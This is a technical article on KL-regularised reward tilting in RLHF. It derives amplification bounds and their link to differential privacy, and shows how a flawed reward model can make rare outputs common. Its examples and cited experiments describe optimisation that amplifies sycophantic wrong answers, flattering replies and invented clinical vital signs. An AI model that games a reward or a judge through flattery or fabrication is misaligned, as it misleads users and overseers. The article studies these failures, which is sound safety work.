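# How far reward tilting can raise the probability of a single output

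## How a reward changes a language model's output probabilities

Reward tilting reweights a language model's output probabilities by an exponential function of a reward. It describes the ideal result of a common stage in building chatbots, in which developers train a model that already writes fluent answers to give answers that score well, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the score comes from a second network that imitates human judgements. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), most RLHF implementations still use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which is the one discussed here.

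Tilting makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. The largest possible increase in a single output's probability matters in practice when that output is harmful and the original model almost never produces it.

### The objective and its optimum

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the theory is simpler for whole responses. Here x is a prompt, y is a complete response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the model responds to x with y before any reward optimisation. This starting model is called the *reference policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that picks actions with certain probabilities, and the action here is the entire response. A reward r(x,y) assigns a number to each prompt and response.

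Suppose training pursued expected reward and nothing else. The best policy would then put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or share it among the texts that tie for first place. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, in the form of the KL divergence:

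KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

This is an average over responses from the new policy π. The quantity averaged is the (natural) logarithm of the factor by which each response's probability has changed. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For a given prompt, the objective is expected reward minus β times KL:

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

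The weight β is the *temperature*. A large β keeps the new policy near the reference, and a small β means stronger optimisation. (Several papers write β for the inverse of this quantity; their numbers appear here after conversion.)

Among all possible policies, exactly one maximises J. It is the *tilted policy*:

π_tilt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

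Z is the *partition function*, the average of exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference policy. Dividing by Z makes the tilted probabilities sum to one.

The proof takes a few lines, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives it in roughly this form. Take logarithms in the definition of the tilted policy: log π_tilt = log π_ref + r/β − log Z. Substitute this into the KL divergence between an arbitrary policy π and the tilted one:

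KL(π‖π_tilt) = KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[r]/β + log Z = log Z − J(π)/β

Multiply by β and rearrange:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π_tilt)

The term β log Z does not depend on π. The other term is zero when π equals the tilted policy and negative otherwise, so the tilted policy is the unique maximiser and the best attainable value is β log Z. This requires Z to be finite. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that Z is always finite when there are finitely many responses or when the reward is bounded above. Physicists know the tilted policy's formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists knew it before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

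The identity also covers policies that are not optimal. Training adjusts a network's weights for a limited number of steps and does not reach the tilted policy exactly. The policy it reaches falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy. The tilted policy is therefore best thought of as the target of training, but only when the objective includes the KL penalty, which some recent work on reasoning models drops.

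The tilted policy approaches the reference model as the temperature β grows without limit. As β shrinks to zero, the policy maximises reward, but *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that it does so only over responses in the support of the reference model. A response with reference probability zero keeps probability zero at any temperature, because tilting only multiplies the reference probability.

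### The amplification ratio

The multiplier on a response is its *amplification ratio*, its new probability divided by its reference probability. Under the tilted policy this is

π_tilt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearrange the equation to give the reward in terms of the ratio: r = β · log(ratio) + β log Z. They use this form to train a model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward network. It also shows that a response becomes more likely exactly when its reward exceeds β log Z. This threshold is at least the reference policy's average reward and at most the highest reward, and it rises as β falls. A response with an above-average reward can therefore still become less likely.

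Adding the same constant c to every reward for a prompt does not change the output probabilities, because it multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(c/β), and the two factors cancel. The constant can differ between prompts, since each prompt has its own Z. Only the differences between rewards for the same prompt matter, and tilting multiplies the odds of response y₁ against response y₂ by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). Doubling every reward, by contrast, has the same effect as halving β.

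As an example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives a curt answer with probability 0.70, a thorough one with probability 0.29 and a flattering one with probability 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively.

At β = 1 the weights exp(r/β) are 1, 1.649 and 2.718, so Z = 0.70 + 0.478 + 0.027 = 1.205. At β = 0.1 the weights are 1, 148.4 and 22,026, and Z = 0.70 + 43.04 + 220.26 = 264.0. Dividing through gives:

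| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Tilted, β = 1 | Ratio, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.1 | Ratio, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0 | 0.70 | 0.581 | 0.83 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Thorough | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.397 | 1.37 | 0.163 | 0.56 |
| Flattering | 1 | 0.01 | 0.023 | 2.26 | 0.834 | 83.4 |

At β = 1 the tilt is mild and the flattering answer remains rare, but at β = 0.1 it receives most of the probability. The thorough answer gains probability at β = 1 but loses it at β = 0.1, although its reward of 0.5 is well above the reference average of 0.155. An answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which rises from 0.187 at β = 1 to 0.558 at β = 0.1.

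The identity holds for the same numbers. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so its objective value is its average reward, 0.155. The optimal value at β = 0.1 is 0.558. The gap of 0.403 should equal 0.1 times the KL divergence from the reference policy to the tilted one, and that divergence is 4.03.

### Rewards learned from human choices

The rewards above were arbitrary. In practice, they may come from a program that marks an answer right or wrong, a language model prompted to act as a judge, or a *reward model*. A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer, which produces a probability for every possible next token, has been replaced with a small linear layer. This new layer takes the network's final internal state as input and produces one number for the whole prompt and response.

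People are better at comparing two answers than at grading one on an absolute scale, so the training data are comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these choices to scores. If the score of y₁ exceeds that of y₂ by d, a person prefers y₁ with probability

sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

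When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log sigmoid(d), where d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores. As Lambert observes, adding a constant to every score leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. This is harmless for tilting, because adding a constant doesn't change the tilted probabilities either. The loss also sets no highest or lowest score, which is a problem for anyone who wants a limit on amplification.

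In Bradley–Terry scoring, a score difference of d between two responses corresponds to preference odds of exp(d) to 1. Tilting multiplies the model's relative odds of the two responses by exp(d/β), which is the human preference odds raised to the power 1/β. If people choose one answer over another two times out of three, the preference odds are 2 to 1. Tilting then multiplies the preferred answer's odds relative to the other by 2 at β = 1, and by 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024, at β = 0.1. A fairly weak preference among annotators becomes a near-total one in the model, even when that preference is mistaken.

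### An output with probability one in a million

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy assigns a probability of one in a million to a harmful output, such as a short reply containing a dangerous instruction.

Average reward barely reflects a harmful reply that the reference policy produces with probability one in a million. Changing that reply's reward from 0 to 1 raises the reference policy's average reward by only one millionth. The KL penalty is also an average, and it does little to prevent amplification. A policy that produces the harmful reply 1% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference has amplified it ten-thousandfold, yet its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.082, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of 0.008 in reward. Someone watching expected reward and total KL during training would see little sign of this change. The amplification ratio is more informative,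 because multiplying it by one in a million gives the new probability of the harmful reply.

The ratio depends on how far the harmful reply's reward exceeds the rewards of other responses. If all other responses have the same reward and β = 0.1, each additional 0.23 of reward multiplies the harmful reply's odds by ten. With a lead of 0.92, the 1% policy just described is exactly optimal. A lead of 1.38 raises the reply's probability from one in a million to about one in two.

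A reward with such an error can look excellent in testing. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified case in which the true reward is 0 for a good output and −1 for a bad one, but an automated judge mistakenly gives bad outputs a small positive score. In the running example, a judge that scores the harmful reply 1.38 and everything else 0 has a mean squared error below 6 × 10⁻⁶ on the reference policy's outputs, yet optimising against it at β = 0.1 produces a model that gives the harmful reply half the time. Testers sampling from the reference policy would need about a million draws to see the mistake once.

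Dandapanthula and colleagues also measured the effect experimentally by having a language model answer trivia questions after a user had voiced belief in a wrong answer. They allowed only two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, so they could compute the tilted policy exactly instead of approximating it by training. The judge was a language model prompted to reward agreement with the user. The model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time before tilting and 37.7% of the time after tilting at β = 0.25, about twelve times as often. Since the growth in a group's total probability is a weighted average of its members' amplification ratios, the probability of at least one wrong answer must have grown twelvefold or more. When the researchers corrected the judge on 256 answers sampled from the original model, the error rate stayed above 33%, because nearly all of those answers were correct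 and so did little to expose the problem.

The judge in that experiment was built to be sycophantic, so the size of the jump is weak evidence about typical judges. A second experiment by the same group is closer to practice. The group trained a small model to write clinical notes against an automated auditor that scored completeness, after a correction based on eight notes sampled from the untrained model. The auditor still overvalued notes with invented vital signs. The share of notes with three or more such inventions rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, while the completeness score also rose. Ordinary training, without an exact tilt, again made a rare fault more common, in this case by a factor of about twelve.

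None of these figures is an upper limit. In the running example, the harmful reply reached even odds because its reward was free to lead by 1.38. If all rewards had to lie in an interval of length 1, no response could lead another by that much. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states bounds on the ratio for bounded rewards, alongside the same KL identity.

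## Computing the largest possible amplification

An output's amplification ratio is exp(r/β)/Z. When rewards are bounded, the numerator is largest at the highest possible reward, so any lower bound on Z gives an *amplification cap*, a number that no output's ratio can exceed. The simplest cap depends only on the temperature β and the *reward range* R, the highest possible reward for a prompt minus the lowest. Knowing more about the reference policy's rewards gives a tighter bound on Z and usually a much lower cap.

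### The range bound

Suppose every response to a prompt has a reward between a and a + R. Then exp(r/β) lies between exp(a/β) and exp((a + R)/β) for every response, and so does Z, which is an average of these numbers. The ratio is largest when the numerator takes its highest value and Z its lowest, which gives exp((a + R)/β) / exp(a/β) = exp(R/β). Swapping the extremes gives the smallest ratio. Hence

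exp(−R/β) ≤ π_tilt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(R/β)

The upper limit is the *range bound*. The lowest reward a cancels, since only differences between rewards matter.

In the running example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. At β = 0.1 the range bound is exp(10), or 22,026, so a harmful reply with reference probability one in a million can reach a probability of at most 2.2%, even if the reward function gives that reply 1 and every other reply 0. The bound is very sensitive to the temperature β. Halving β to 0.05 squares the bound to about 485 million, which is too large to limit the probability of this reply.

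Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) state both inequalities, up to constant factors, in the alignment paper *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They regard the exponential upper limit as a weakness of the KL penalty and show that adding a χ² penalty lowers the limit to roughly 1 + R/β.

R has to be the range of the whole response's reward. Some training set-ups add up a reward from every step, so the total can have a very large range even when the range per step is small. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives an example in which each step offers two actions with rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy picks each with equal probability, and the process stops after a random number of steps. The optimal policy takes the rewarded action with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/β)), so a run of N rewarded actions has an amplification ratio of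 (2p)^N. Since p is above one half, this ratio grows without limit as N grows, although no single reward exceeds 1. At β = 0.1, a run of 20 rewarded actions is about a million times as likely as under the reference policy.

The cap also holds only if the reference policy stays the same throughout training. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains image generators and periodically replaces the reference model with a recent snapshot of the model in training, because a fixed reference limits the probability of good outputs that it rarely produces. After each replacement, the cap applies relative to the new reference. If every round reaches its tilted policy, two rounds at β = 0.1 with the same reward have the same effect as one round at β = 0.05, so the cap relative to the original model is again 485 million.

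### Events and odds

A dangerous instruction can be worded in many ways. Let E be any set of responses, such as all replies that contain the instruction, and let p be its total probability under the reference policy. The factor by which E's probability grows is a weighted average of its members' ratios, so the range bound also applies to E. The number of wordings matters only through its effect on p.

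A slightly sharper statement uses odds, meaning the probability that E happens divided by the probability that it does not. Z cancels in this comparison:

odds_tilt(E) / odds_ref(E) = (average of exp(r/β) over reference responses in E) / (average of exp(r/β) over reference responses outside E)

The upper average is at most exp((a + R)/β) and the lower one is at least exp(a/β). Tilting therefore multiplies the odds of any event by at most exp(R/β). Nothing better is possible from p, R and β alone, because a reward of a + R for everything in E and a for everything else reaches the limit exactly. Writing K for exp(R/β) and converting the odds back to a probability gives

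π_tilt(E) ≤ pK / (1 − p + pK)

The table compares this with the range bound at R = 1 and β = 0.1.

| Reference probability p | Limit from the range bound, pK | Limit from the odds form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | none (above 100%) | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | none (above 100%) | 95.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | none (above 100%) | 68.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 22.0% | 18.1% |
| 1 in a million | 2.20% | 2.16% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.022% | 0.022% |

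For rare events the two agree, and the range bound is easier to use. Both also hold for the average over a set of prompts that share the same R and β, with p as the average reference probability. (For the odds form this works because the right-hand side is a concave function of p.)

Some entries in the table are empty because no probability can exceed 1. An output with reference probability p therefore cannot have a ratio above 1/p, whatever the reward. For the harmful reply, this cap is one million. The range bound is tighter than this cap only when R/β is below log(1/p), which is 13.8 here. With R = 1, that means a temperature β above 0.072.

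If a policy always gives the same response, and the reference policy gives that response with probability p, then log(1/p) is also the policy's KL divergence from the reference, and its penalty is β·log(1/p). *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this penalty for the least likely action, counted once per step, to bound how much the KL penalty can lower the best attainable value. For the harmful reply at β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.38. If rewards range only from 0 to 1, a policy that always gives the harmful reply therefore scores worse on the objective than the reference policy.

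Tilting changes the odds between two single responses by the factor exp((r₁ − r₂)/β) given in the previous section. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, conclude from this that the tilted policy still prefers the worse answer if the reference policy disfavours the better one strongly enough. The same limit is useful when the output being boosted is harmful. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the harmful reply cannot overtake any response with a reference probability above 2.2%, because the odds would have to change by a factor of more than 22,026.

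### The same calculation in differential privacy

Privacy researchers derived nearly the same inequality for a different purpose. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing results computed from personal data. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any output by at most exp(ε). McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, introduced a general method for choosing a good output under this constraint, now known as the exponential mechanism. Given a dataset D, it selects output y with probability proportional to

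exp(ε · u(D,y) / (2Δ))

Here u(D,y) measures how good the output is, and the sensitivity Δ is the most that one person's data can change u for any output.

The proof of privacy compares the probability of y under two datasets that differ in one person's data. Each probability is a numerator divided by a normaliser, as in the tilted policy. Changing one person's data changes the exponent by at most ε/2, so the numerator changes by a factor of at most exp(ε/2). The normaliser is a sum of terms that each change by at most this factor, so it also changes by at most exp(ε/2). The two probabilities therefore differ by a factor of at most exp(ε/2) · exp(ε/2) = exp(ε).

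*KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explicitly identifies the tilted policy as the exponential mechanism with the reference probability as an additional factor. This factor doesn't affect the privacy proof. The paper's lemma implies that if two reward functions differ by at most Δ on every response, the two tilted policies' probabilities for any response differ by a factor of at most exp(2Δ/β).

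The range bound is a special case of the bound for two rewards. If one reward is constant at the midpoint of the range, its tilted policy is the reference policy, and the other reward is never more than R/2 from the midpoint. Setting Δ = R/2 gives a factor of exp(R/β).

If a developer retrains a reward model and no score changes by more than 0.05, the general lemma implies that at β = 0.1 no output's tilted probability changes by more than a factor of exp(1), or about 2.7. Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, note that the proof still works with half the range of the score changes in place of Δ. The same bound of 2.7 therefore holds if every score rises by between 2.95 and 3.05.

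Rogers and Steinke also explain a property of the exponential mechanism that the usual two-sided inequality leaves out. In terms of tilting, the logarithm of the amplification ratio is r/β − log Z, and its values across all responses lie in an interval of length R/β. This interval must contain zero, since the probabilities cannot all rise or all fall. A response can therefore come close to the upper limit only if no response comes close to the lower one. In the three-response example of the previous section, the flattering answer had a ratio of 83.4 at β = 0.1 and the curt answer had a ratio of 0.0038. The first ratio is 22,026 times the second, which is the full range bound, but the curt answer's decrease contributes more to that factor than the flattering answer's increase.

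### Sharper caps from the reference policy's rewards

The range bound assumes that Z has its lowest possible value, which requires almost all reference responses to have the lowest possible reward. This assumption nearly holds if the harmful reply alone earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Z is then 1.022 and the ratio is 21,552. The assumption could also nearly hold on a hard task that the reference policy almost never solves, if the grader mistakenly gives the harmful output a high reward. On most prompts, many reference responses score well above the minimum, which raises Z and makes the range bound loose.

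The average reward already gives a better limit. Let r_max be the highest possible reward and m the reference policy's mean reward for the prompt. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of exp(r/β) is at least exp(m/β). Replacing Z with this smaller number gives

ratio ≤ exp((r_max − m)/β)

If the reference policy's average reward is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the cap on amplification at β = 0.1 falls from 22,026 to exp(4), or about 55. The harmful reply's highest possible probability then falls from 2.2% to 0.0055%.

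Knowing how often the reference policy scores well can help even more. Suppose a fraction q of its responses score at least t. These responses alone contribute at least q·exp(t/β) to Z, so

ratio ≤ exp((r_max − t)/β) / q

In *Faster Differentially Private Top-k Selection*, Wu and Zhang (2024) use a similar shortcut to show that the exponential mechanism rarely selects a poor output. They keep only the best output's term in the normaliser.

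Every choice of t gives a valid cap, and the best choice makes q·exp(t/β) as large as possible. At β = 0.1, raising t by 0.23 improves the cap as long as q falls by less than a factor of ten. The three-response example shows how much each fact is worth:

| Known fact about the reference policy | Lower limit on Z | Cap at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards lie between 0 and 1 | 1 | 22,026 |
| The mean reward is 0.155 | 4.71 | 4,675 |
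| 30% of responses score at least 0.5 | 44.5 | 495 |
| 1% of responses score 1 | 220 | 100 |
| The full distribution of rewards | 264 (exact) | 83.4 (exact) |

Reward tilting weights responses exponentially in their reward, so a few with rewards near the maximum can contribute more to the normalizing constant Z than all the others combined.

These sharper caps require only an upper limit on the reward, as does Dymetman's condition for a finite Z. Some natural rewards have no lower limit, such as a negative squared error, which is at most zero but can be arbitrarily low.

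For such rewards, a few very low scores can change the mean a lot. If one in a hundred responses from the reference policy with an average of 0.6 now scores −100, the mean drops to about −0.4, and the cap based on it rises from 55 to about 1.3 million. Such outliers barely change the cap based on a quantile, which is exp(4)/0.5, or about 109, if half the responses still score at least 0.6.

A developer who knows the harmful reply's reward can use it in place of r_max. The resulting limit also applies to any output with the same or a lower reward. If the harmful reply scores 0.5 and a tenth of reference responses score at least 0.8, its ratio at β = 0.1 is at most exp(−3)/0.1, or 0.50, so tilting at least halves its probability.

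Setting t equal to the harmful reply's reward removes the exponential, so the ratio is at most 1/q, where q is the fraction of reference responses that score at least as well as the harmful reply. If 5% do, tilting cannot make the harmful reply more than 20 times as likely at any temperature. The bound holds even if the reward has no upper limit, provided Z is finite. When no other response scores as well as the harmful one, q equals p and the bound is the trivial cap 1/p. Large amplification therefore requires an output that scores higher than almost all of the reference policy's responses.

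### Two exact cases

For some reward distributions Z has a simple formula, and the ratio follows exactly. Take a checker that gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let q be the reference policy's pass rate. Then Z = 1 − q + q·exp(1/β), and every passing response has the ratio

exp(1/β) / (1 − q + q·exp(1/β))

At β = 0.1 this is 21,552 when one response in a million passes, 957 when one in a thousand passes, and 10.0 when one in ten passes. Once q is well above exp(−1/β), which is about 1 in 22,000 here, the ratio is close to 1/q. Lowering the temperature further then changes very little, because nearly all the probability is already on passing responses. Tilting keeps their relative proportions the same, since they all have the same reward. If the harmful reply passes the checker along with a tenth of the reference policy's responses, its probability rises from one in a million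 to about one in 100,000, and stronger optimisation barely raises it further.

With normally distributed rewards there is no cap. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that Z depends only on how the reference policy's rewards are distributed, and not on the responses themselves. It equals the moment generating function of that distribution, evaluated at 1/β. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the standard formula gives Z = exp(m/β + s²/(2β²)), and therefore

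ratio = exp((r − m)/β − s²/(2β²))

Z is finite, but the ratio grows without bound as the reward increases. Under the tilted policy, rewards are still normally distributed with standard deviation s, but their mean rises from m to m + s²/β. With s = 1 and β = 0.1, the new mean is ten standard deviations above the old one. The reference policy produces a reward at least that high about once in 10²³ responses. A response with exactly that reward has a ratio of exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹.

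No real model has exactly normal rewards. With a length limit there are finitely many responses, so one of them has the highest reward, and the amplification of each response has a trivial cap. But a bell-shaped histogram of a few thousand sampled rewards doesn't show where the highest reward lies, so the mean and standard deviation don't give a usable cap.

### Why sampling is a poor way to estimate Z

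Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, but in the normal example, sampling responses is not a practical way to estimate it. Half of Z comes from responses whose rewards are at least ten standard deviations above the mean, and a sample of any realistic size contains none of them. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonably precise estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples for a standard normal reward at β = 0.1. The usual variance formula gives an even larger number, since bringing the standard error down to the size of Z itself takes about exp(100), or 3 × 10⁴³, samples.

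Bounded rewards reduce the problem. Suppose one reference response in 10,000 earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, so that Z = 3.2 at β = 0.1. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing no top-scoring response. The estimate of Z is then 1, and the resulting cap is more than three times too high, which is safe but overly conservative. If the sample contains one top-scoring response, the estimate is 23 and the cap is about seven times too low, so a developer relying on it would underestimate the risk. In the worst case for R = 1 and β = 0.1, a standard error of 10% requires about 550,000 samples per prompt, which is feasible for a few important prompts but not for a whole training set.

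A quantile is much easier to estimate. The developer samples n reference responses and counts how many score at least t. The standard error of the resulting fraction is √(q(1 − q)/n), which doesn't depend on the temperature or the size of the rewards. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 responses score at least 0.8. The estimated cap at β = 0.1 is exp(2)/0.1, or about 74. If the true fraction is 0.08, about two standard errors lower, the cap rises only to about 92.

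Trying many thresholds on the same sample and keeping the lowest cap is a mistake, because it favours thresholds where the sampled fraction happens to be too high. Choosing t in advance, or on a separate sample, avoids this. Pooling responses from different prompts is also a mistake, because each prompt has its own Z, and a good average can hide a prompt on which almost every response scores near the minimum.

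Matrenok and colleagues go further by training on each reward's rank among reference rewards. This makes the rewards uniformly distributed, so Z is known in advance. They estimate the ranks from 1, 3 or 20 reference responses per prompt, depending on the dataset. Such small samples can work in training, where errors partly average out over many prompts, but a cap for a single prompt needs a more precise estimate.

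### Limits on the KL divergence

A bounded reward range also limits how far the tilted policy as a whole can move from the reference policy. No log ratio exceeds R/β, so their average, the KL divergence, does not either:

KL(π_tilt‖π_ref) ≤ R/β

With the mean reward in place of the minimum, the same argument gives (r_max − m)/β.

When R/β is small, a different limit is better. Rogers and Steinke prove it for the exponential mechanism, and the proof carries over directly. Let f be the log ratio, which lies in an interval of length R/β. Under the tilted policy the average of f is the KL divergence, while the average of exp(−f) is the sum of π_tilt · (π_ref/π_tilt), which is exactly 1. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about random variables confined to an interval, states that the average of exp(−f) is at most exp(−(average of f) + (R/β)²/8). Combining these facts gives 1 ≤ exp(−KL + R²/(8β²)),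 or

KL(π_tilt‖π_ref) ≤ R²/(8β²)

This is the lower of the two limits when R/β is below 8. With R = 1 and β = 0.5, it is 0.5, while the simpler limit is 2. At β = 0.1, it is 12.5, above the simpler limit of 10. Neither limit is tight there, since a pass/fail reward produces a divergence of at most about 6.7, which happens when roughly four in 10,000 reference responses pass.

Neither limit can replace the range bound. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, a policy could give the harmful reply 76% of the time and still satisfy the KL limit of 10.

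## Why a reward model's raw scores give no usable range

Most of the caps in the previous section depend on the highest possible reward. That maximum is obvious for a program that marks answers right or wrong, but not for a reward model's *raw score*, the number its last layer outputs before clipping or any other transformation. Neither the network's design nor its training sets a useful limit on this score.

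A reward model's last layer outputs a weighted sum of the coordinates of the network's final internal state, and this sum can be any real number. Bradley–Terry training uses a sigmoid only in the loss, so the scores used in the tilt never pass through it.

### Training on one-sided preferences

Suppose annotators compare two responses n times and choose the first one k times. Let d be the first response's score minus the second's. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when sigmoid(d) equals k/n, which gives

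d = log( k / (n − k) )

The best-fitting gap d between two responses' scores is log(wins/losses), counting the first response's wins and losses against the second. Eight wins out of ten give a gap of 1.39, and 99 out of 100 give 4.60. If the first response wins all n comparisons, the loss is n·log(1 + exp(−d)), which keeps falling toward zero as d grows, so no finite gap is best.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that an infinite gap gives the losing response probability zero under the tilted policy at any temperature, so the KL penalty cannot prevent this. The penalty also weakens gradually as preferences approach certainty. The data can be unanimous even when people disagree. In the paper's example, people prefer one response 80% of the time, but a small sample can easily show 100%. Three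 comparisons all favour that response with probability 0.51, and a single comparison is always unanimous. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, consider deterministic preferences the usual case and use the preference probability itself as the reward, which cannot exceed 1.

Real reward models still output finite scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this to underfitting: the network never reaches the infinite optimum, partly because training is regularised. Part of the reason is also that the loss flattens as the gap d grows. For a unanimous pair, its slope is 1 − sigmoid(d) per comparison, which is 0.27 at a gap of 1, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. If d were the only parameter being trained, gradient descent would raise it roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so ten times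 as many steps would add about 2.3 to the gap. At β = 0.1, that increase multiplies the relative odds of the two responses by ten billion.

A real network computes all its scores from the same weights, and they don't move so simply. But the size of a gap between scores still depends partly on when the developer stopped training, which has nothing to do with what annotators prefer. Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward network, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it therefore loses the protection that an underfitted reward network provides.

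### Score gaps at low temperature

At β = 0.1, a score gap of 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference, multiplies the relative odds of two responses by exp(10). This is the largest factor that rewards between 0 and 1 allow, and a moderate preference is enough to reach it.

The same gap in score represents a much smaller difference in people's preferences when those preferences are near certain. One unit of score raises a preference from 50% to 73%, or from 99% to 99.6%, and tilting gives both increases the same weight.

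In the running example, suppose the scores of ordinary reference responses are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the reward model mistakenly scores the harmful reply 8 points above their mean. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap corresponds to a predicted 99.97% chance that annotators would choose the harmful reply over a response with an average score.

If the mean reward is zero, ordinary responses contribute exp(1/(2β²)) to Z by the formula for normal rewards, which is exp(50) at β = 0.1. The harmful reply contributes 10⁻⁶ · exp(80), or about exp(66.2). Its odds under the tilted policy are therefore exp(16.2), or about eleven million to one. It receives more than 99.9999% of the probability, so its amplification ratio is almost exactly one million, the trivial cap 1/p.

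Lower scores give very different results:

| Harmful reply's score above the mean | Predicted preference over an average response | Tilted probability, β = 1 | Tilted probability, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.009% | 0.0001% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.024% | 2.2% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 0.067% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.18% | 99.99999% |

With a score of 5, the harmful reply becomes 90 times as likely at β = 1 but stays at one in a million at β = 0.1, because the highest-scoring ordinary responses gain so much that its score only equals the threshold β log Z. At β = 0.1, raising the score to 7 makes the reply's probability nearly 100%. The predicted preferences in these two rows differ by about half a percentage point, and no realistic annotation budget would be enough to measure that difference for a reply this rare.

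Assuming a normal distribution makes it harder for the harmful reply to become likely, because the distribution includes ordinary responses with arbitrarily high scores, which take probability away from that reply. If no ordinary response scored more than 5 above the mean, a score of 4.9 would be enough to give the harmful reply half the probability.

### What "unbounded" means

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) acknowledges in a footnote that a network with a limited input length must have a highest score. A brute-force search for the text that achieves it is impossible, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹⁰⁷ texts of 1,000 tokens.

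For many networks, a formula gives a ceiling without any search. Many current language models normalise the final internal state before the output layer: they divide it by its root-mean-square size and multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. If the state has D coordinates, its length after the division is at most √D. Let v be the list of output weights, each multiplied by the corresponding gain, and let ‖v‖ be its length. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and leaving out any constant added to all scores,

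−√D · ‖v‖ ≤ score ≤ √D · ‖v‖

For a model with D = 4,096, the score has a ceiling of 64‖v‖, while states pointing in random directions would have scores with a standard deviation of about ‖v‖. The score reaches the ceiling only if the state points exactly along v, and there is no reason to expect any text to produce such a state.

If ‖v‖ = 1, the formula gives R = 128 and a range bound of exp(1,280) at β = 0.1, or about 10⁵⁵⁶. This bound is valid but useless for the harmful reply, because R would have to be below 1.38 to improve on the trivial cap of 1/p. Raw scores do have a maximum, but calling them unbounded is shorthand for the fact that nobody knows a limit close enough to typical scores to improve on that cap.

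### When no optimal policy exists

Theoretical work often puts no limit on response length. There are then infinitely many responses, so the scores may have no maximum and the tilted policy may not exist. Whether Z is finite, as Dymetman's condition requires, depends on how quickly high scores become rare, and sometimes on the temperature.

Normally distributed scores satisfy the condition at every temperature. If the probability of a score above t is exp(−t/b), then Z = 1/(1 − b/β) when β is greater than b, and Z is infinite otherwise. With b = 0.2, an optimal policy exists at β = 0.4, where Z = 2, but not at β = 0.1. If the tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential, Z is infinite at all temperatures. Kwa and colleagues define such distributions as *heavy-tailed*.

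If Z is infinite, the objective has no maximum. Capping every reward at some ceiling c gives a finite partition function Z_c, and the policy tilted by the capped rewards attains an objective value of β log Z_c. The original rewards are at least as high as the capped ones, so the same policy does at least as well under them. As c rises, Z_c grows without limit, and so does the attainable objective.

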